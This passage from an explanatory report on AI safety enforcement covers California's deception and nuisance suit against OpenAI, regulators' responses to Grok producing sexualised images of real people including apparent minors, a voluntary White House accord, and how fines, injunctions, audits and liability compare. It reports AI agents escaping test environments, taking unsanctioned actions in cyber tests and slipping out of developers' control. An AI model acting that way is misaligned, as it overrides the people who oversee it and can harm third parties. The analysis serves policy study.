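He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the state would have had to argue about deception during a test. The law's own remedy is also limited to a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

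Breaking the older law can cost a company more. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading message as a separate violation. For 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million. In 2022, about six years after the state filed the case, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

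OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against instructions.

The first part of this reply has some support. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models also escaped from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, and that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in cyber tests, only two of them by an OpenAI model. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. However, the fact that other companies had similar problems is a poor defence against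 a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. It could help more against the nuisance claim, if the court asks how much care a reasonable developer would have taken.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He complains that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. A court may have to settle this. The dispute shows how much an investigator depends on records that only the company holds. The same would be true in a misuse case, where the evidence would be private chat logs and account reviews.

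California acted quickly for a case of this kind. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued less than four months after the disclosure. Between the disclosure and the suit, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Bonta filed.

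### Grok and the undressed photographs

Regulators moved faster against Grok, xAI's chatbot, over a common kind of misuse. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

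Most of the official response came within a month.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tool in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, temporarily blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, and X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing |
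| 16 January | California's attorney general sends xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |

Regulators took these actions under laws on online safety, child protection and sexual images, which already made much of this material illegal. None of the actions depended on a frontier safety standard. The images harmed a great many people, but no single incident came near SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Regulators also had unusually good evidence, because anyone could see the images on X. They would have no such public evidence if a company's AI helped someone plan a virus experiment in a private conversation.

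The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest measure. They needed little proof and put immediate pressure on the company, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X promised better safeguards.

X made its changes within about three weeks of the first wave of images, so public pressure had some effect. It's less clear how well the changes worked, because Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the 14 January announcement still got sexualised images in response to most of their requests. A regulator would have been wrong to close its case because of the announcement, and so has good reason to test a promised safeguard before accepting it.

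Formal penalties can be large, but they take much longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. That case concerned issues such as misleading account verification, which are simpler to judge than the safeguards around an image generator.

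The law also had gaps. In February, Ofcom explained that it couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Ofcom could therefore act on only one of the two places where the same model could produce the same picture.

### What a voluntary promise is worth in court

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

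Internal controls are the routines a company uses to make sure staff follow its rules, such as requiring two people to approve a release. An auditor can check whether these controls exist and whether staff follow them. But under this timetable the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without a common benchmark. A company could also prefer an auditor with low expectations, and the same problem could arise with the private verifiers that Congress is considering.

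Missing the December deadline would probably not by itself give anyone a case against a company. The promise becomes more useful in court when the company uses it to reassure people. For example, if a company advertised that an independent auditor had approved safeguards the auditor had never seen, a state could sue for deception under the kind of law that Bonta is using. Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also rests partly on a claim of deception. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

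If a large developer writes the accord's commitments into its safety framework, breaking them also violates SB 53, a California law. In a negligence case, a victim's lawyer could cite the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

Enforcing companies' safety promises may lead them to promise less. A prosecutor can check a claim like "we test every model for 200 hours" but can check almost nothing in "we take safety seriously." If courts punish only specific promises, lawyers will advise companies to write vague ones. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a framework that covers listed subjects, but it doesn't require any numbers. A legal minimum would work better because it would apply even to companies that promised nothing.

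### Fines, injunctions, audits and liability

These cases involve several ways to enforce a standard, which differ in how fast they work and what someone has to prove.

| Tool | Speed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Usually many months or years | Proof that the company broke a particular rule |
| Injunction, a court order to do or stop something | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a permanent one | For a temporary order, a good chance of winning and a risk of harm in the meantime |
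| Audit | Weeks or months, and possible before any harm | No proof of wrongdoing, but access to records, staff and systems |
| Liability, meaning compensation for victims | Usually years after the harm | Proof of harm and of its cause, and usually of carelessness or a defective product |

Fines work best for breaches that are easy to prove, such as a late report or a refusal to hand over documents. They work badly when a regulator has to prove that safeguards were too weak, because the standard is often vague and the company has more experts than the regulator. A fine also comes too late to stop a dangerous model, though the prospect of one may deter other companies from breaking the standard.

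An injunction is the only one of the four that can quickly force a company to stop. If a newly released model was helping people hack into hospitals, a judge could order the company to switch off that ability while the case continued. But judges have little experience of such systems, and an order to add "adequate safeguards" would lead to disputes over what was adequate. An order to achieve a measurable result, such as blocking a certain share of a set of test attacks, would be easier to enforce. An injunction also can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

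Audits produce the evidence on which the other tools depend. An auditor who had examined OpenAI's test environment in June might have found the weakness that the agents used in July. Someone would still need the power to act on that finding, because a company can ignore an unfavorable report.

Liability is the hardest to use against misuse, because a criminal stands between the company and the victim. The company will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and that the same help was available elsewhere. In most American civil cases, the victim has to show that the company's failure was more likely than not a cause. If the only evidence is how much the model raises attackers' chances of success, the probability that a given successful attack depended on it is

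(chance with the model − chance without it) ÷ chance with the model.

If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as Active Site estimated in its laboratory trial, the probability that AI caused the success is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. The victim would lose, because the probability passes 50% only if AI more than doubles the chance of success. A victim with the attacker's chat logs could make a much stronger case by showing that the model had supplied a step the attacker had failed to work out alone. That evidence might not exist if the company had deleted the conversations under a zero-retention contract.

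European law is about to become more favourable to victims. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. The company also remains liable if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, which partly answers the argument that the criminal is to blame. The victim must still show that weak safeguards made the product defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the savings a fraud victim sends to a scammer.

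For the worst misuse, even a perfect liability system would deter too little, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a model creates a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $200 million. A safeguard that prevented the attack for $500 million a year would benefit society but cost the company more than it saved. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if the cover were large enough, and it would give insurers a reason to check the safeguards. But insurers would have to set premiums for an attack that has never happened, using the same poor estimates that regulators have.
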